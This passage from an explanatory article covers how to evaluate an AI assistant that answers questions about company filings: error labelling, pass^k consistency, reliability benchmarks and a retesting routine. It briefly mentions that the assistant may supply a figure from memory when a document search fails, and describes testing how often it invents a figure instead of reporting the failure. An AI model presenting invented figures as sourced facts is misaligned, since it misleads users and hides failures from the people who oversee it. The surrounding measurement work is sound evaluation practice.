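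Other comparisons have been more favourable. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model label the errors of agents that solve reasoning problems. The model agreed with people on 88.0% of labels, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other (86.8%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54, probably because most labels don't apply to most errors, so chance agreement is common.

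| Study | Kappa, model and people | Kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Beesetty, original instructions | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Beesetty, the people's instructions | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| *AlphaDiana* | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Cemri and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.84–0.92 |

Kappa depends on the number of categories and how common each one is, so comparisons within a row mean more than comparisons between rows. A model that reaches 0.54 where people reach 0.47 is doing about as well as the definitions allow. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), kappa between a model and a person was 0.72 for failures described in research papers and 0.81 for those reported on GitHub. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) reports 0.73 between a panel of four models and four experts, but only for broad areas of failure. In *CooperBench* (2026), experts agreed with a model's labels in 48 of 50 cases,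 though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 86%.

Models can sort errors about as well as people when both use the same tested definitions. But a good result with one model and set of definitions may not hold with another. In *MAESTRO* (2026), different models gave different causes for the same failures, even when given identical inputs and definitions. The owner of the filings assistant should sort the first 100 errors by hand, give a model the resulting definitions, and compare its labels with a person's on errors that neither has seen.

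### Failures that nobody reads

User reports can misrepresent how common each kind of error is, because users report what they notice. Reading only reported errors might still save the owner time compared with drawing errors at random. But suppose users report 80% of the wrong units, 10% of the wrong years and 25% of everything else. The assistant's 200 errors would then lead to about 64 reports, of which 40 concern wrong units and only nine concern wrong years, even though wrong years are the most common kind of error.

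Reading only the answers that the checker rejected has a similar effect, because the 60 wrong answers it accepted include the errors it is worst at detecting. To find such errors, someone has to mark a random sample of the accepted answers. About one in 13 of these is wrong, so a sample of 260 should contain about 20 errors.

It also helps to read some of the successes. Pitre and colleagues had a model look for errors in 500 discussions that ended in the right answer, without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed discussions, at 35%, but sticking with a wrong interpretation of the problem was much more common in failed ones (60%) than in successful ones (8%). Someone who read only the failures would have missed this difference and might have put too much effort into reducing reasoning errors.

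### Fixing a cause and measuring again

The tests indicated that ambiguous questions were the main cause of the 45 wrong-year errors. The owner therefore instructs the assistant to look up when the company's fiscal year ends and to state the exact period in its answer. To test the fix, the owner asks the old and new versions the same 500 new questions.

Suppose the old version gets 100 of these wrong, 45 of them with the wrong year. The new version makes only 15 wrong-year errors, but it also fails on ten questions that the old version answered correctly, so it gets 80 wrong in total. New errors like these can outweigh the benefit. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on 198 difficult science questions, both on its own and with three different harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and keep notes. Each harness fixed 8 to 13 answers that the model had got wrong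 on its own, but led to wrong answers on 18 to 36 questions that it had got right.

After a fix, one kind of error can also make up a larger share of all errors without becoming more common. If both versions make 25 errors with units, these rise from 25% of the old version's errors to 31% of the new version's, because the new version makes fewer other errors. Pitre and colleagues found that a larger share of failed discussions involved premature or mistaken agreement when the models had tools, yet retrieval made such errors less common overall. To compare two versions, the owner should therefore count each kind of error per 1,000 answers, not as a share of the errors.

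## Testing whether the system gives the same answer again

Some of the difference between two versions of an assistant is due to chance, because even an unchanged assistant can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the filings assistant always gets 750 of its 1,000 questions right, always gets 150 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. Each run scores about 80%, but about 50 answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. A single run can't show which questions are unstable.

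### Why answers change

The most obvious cause of varying answers is the random draw that picks each token. Developers can often switch it off by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so the software always takes the most probable token. Small numerical differences remain because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and their agents' results still varied.

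Answers can also change with the wording of the question, so a user who asks for "2024 sales" may get a different figure from one who asks for "revenue in fiscal 2024". The answer can also change if a document search times out, because the assistant may then try again, report the failure or supply the missing information from memory.

The model itself can also change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Software that still requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one.

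### At least once, or every time

If a system attempts a task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 59%, meaning that it succeeds in all of five runs of a task only 59% of the time. Another agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest also has 90% accuracy, but its pass^5 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to use, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to people.

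Systems with the filings assistant's accuracy of 80% can differ just as much.

| Pattern of errors | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has an 80% chance of a right answer | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| The filings assistant (750 always right, 100 right half the time, 150 always wrong) | 84.7% | 75.3% |
| The same 200 questions always fail | 80% | 80% |

A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out the successful attempt, as a good set of tests can for code. If someone gets five different revenue figures and one is right, they still have to find out which one. For an assistant that should give the same figure to many customers, pass^k is the better measure.

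An evaluator who has run a question n times and got c right answers can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only right answers:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If five of six runs are right, 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, and this method's estimates are too high on average. The evaluator should calculate pass^k for each question and then average the results, because overall accuracy doesn't show how the failures are spread across questions.

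Repeated runs don't expose the 150 questions that the assistant always gets wrong unless someone marks the answers.

### Easy questions, asked many times

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to measure how consistently models get easy questions right. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. Each family starts from one question, and the other three change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original question without tools. They then gave every question six times to each of 18 models.

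The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly in each of four runs, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | One run right | At least one of four runs right | All four runs right | All 16 runs in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
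| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest family score, 92.4%. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right 70% of the time. It does better because it gets about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time and is almost always right on the others, so asking it again hardly helps. GPT-6 Luna is much less stable, and three more attempts raise its chance of at least one right answer by more than ten percentage points.

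Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. This is a generous test of ability, because a model passes with one right answer in 16 runs, even if it fails one of the four questions every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and lack of ability seems the more likely explanation for those failures.

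The results strongly support testing several wordings of a question. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. The original question had the most failures only about a quarter of the time, as chance would predict, so testing it alone would have missed most of the problems. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

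About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. On families without pictures, which are more relevant to an assistant that reads filings as text, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% at its low-effort reasoning setting, mostly because of questions about mathematics and following rules, while its single-run accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 90.9%. An owner who lowers this setting to save money may therefore lose a lot of consistency but see little change in single-run accuracy.

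These scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly in a single attempt, but no person made 16 attempts, so there is no human score to compare with 92.4%. This strict measure also magnifies marking errors. A grader that wrongly rejected 0.3% of right answers at random would fail a perfect model on nearly 5% of families.

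### Separating consistency from accuracy

A model's pass^k usually rises when its accuracy does, so a higher score doesn't show that the model has become more consistent for its level of ability. A Princeton study of agents by Rabanser and colleagues tries to measure reliability separately from accuracy, and found that reliability improved far less. Its final version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

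The study uses twelve metrics, in four groups.

| Quality | What the metrics compare | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Success or failure, the kinds of action taken, their order, and the resources used | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Faults injected with a probability of 20%, altered formats, five paraphrases of each task |
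| Predictability | Confidence and results, by calibration, discrimination and Brier score | The agent rates its confidence after finishing |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | A model reads the record of each task |

When each run of a task either succeeds or fails, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Out of five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average could hide the catastrophic damage an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

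On Princeton University's tracker, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models became moderately more reliable on the customer-service tasks and barely more reliable on the research tasks, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than their predecessors. When tools broke, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 92% of their accuracy. The agents differed more when the instructions were reworded, and the most sensitive one kept only 76%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

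In late November 2026, the tracker still had no models newer than that generation, so it can't show whether reliability has kept lagging. In Google DeepMind's exam, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than Fable 5.1 on family pass^4 and about eight points higher on single-run accuracy. The 24-point gain is large in practice, but most of it could follow from the higher accuracy.

The Princeton metrics don't fully separate consistency from accuracy either. An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. The least accurate agent on the tracker, with 17% accuracy, scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one with 50% accuracy scores 0.55. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because an agent that succeeds in a sixth of its runs can't score below 0.44, while one that succeeds in half of them can score zero. Two different wrong answers also count as the same outcome, though a customer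 who was told first that revenue was $4.31 billion and then that it was $43.1 billion probably wouldn't call the assistant consistent.

The study also excludes deliberate attacks and tests each benchmark with only one harness. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory also need tests of whether they recover from failures and whether people can govern them.

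### Answers that change from day to day

Asking a question five times in one afternoon can't show whether the answer will change next month. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its 2026 benchmark. Its team marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. To count as consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

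Many of the answers were accurate throughout. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a few cases, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. Some chatbots also presented outdated figures or policies as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

Giving the same answer over time is a fault when the facts have changed. If a benefit rises on Monday, a chatbot that gives the same figure on Sunday and Monday must be wrong on at least one of those days. Evaluators need an answer key that gives the correct answer for each date. Asking a question once a day can't show whether a different answer came from chance, new search results or a new model. Asking it several times on the same day would show how much of the variation is chance.

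### A routine for retesting

The owner of the filings assistant can start with 200 questions drawn at random from those users ask, and keep this set fixed and hidden from the people who adjust the assistant. The assistant answers each question five times as the user worded it and once for each of three paraphrases, which a person should first check have the same meaning as the original. This produces 1,600 answers, but many will be identical, so a reviewer has to mark each distinct answer to a question only once. In a separate run, the owner can make a fifth of the document searches fail and count how often the assistant invents a figure instead of reporting the problem.

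The owner should repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions, its reasoning setting or the document search changes. A monthly test is also worthwhile, since a provider can change something without the owner noticing. The owner should also retest when users' questions shift. Suppose the assistant gets half of all pension questions right and about 82% of the others. If pension questions rise from 5% to 15% of the total, its overall accuracy falls from 80% to about 77%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The owner should then weight the old results by the new mix and add more pension questions to the test set.

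Using the same questions each time makes a decline easier to detect. If a tenth of the 200 questions are unstable, as in the example above, an unchanged assistant will usually score between 78% and 82% on a single run. The 5.5-point margin calculated earlier for 200 answers is wider because it includes chance differences in which questions were sampled, and those affect both versions of the assistant equally when they answer the same set.

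To tell a real decline from chance, the owner can compare five runs of each question before the change with five runs after it. A question counts as worse if it falls from at least four right answers to at most one, and as better if it rises from at most one to at least four. If the assistant gets a question right half the time both before and after the change, that question will count as worse only about 3.5% of the time, and is equally likely to count as better.

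Suppose that after a model update the answers to 14 questions get worse and the answers to four get better. If the update made no difference overall, at least 14 of these 18 answers would get worse only about 1.5% of the time, so the decline is probably real. With ten worse and six better, the corresponding chance would be 23%, and the system's owner would have little reason to blame the update.

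Even if nothing has changed, a monthly test with a 5% threshold could raise at least one false alarm in up to 46% of years. Before concluding that the assistant has got worse, the owner can repeat the test on 200 new questions and send more answers to a reviewer in the meantime. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence against a small decline. An update that breaks 1% of questions will break about two of the 200, too few to distinguish from chance.

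The marking also has to stay the same. If the grader is a model, an update to it can look like a change in the assistant. The owner should keep a batch of old answers and have the grader mark them again at each test. If the marks differ by more than they do between two runs on the same day, the grader has changed, and the owner has to remeasure its true-positive and false-positive rates before comparing scores.
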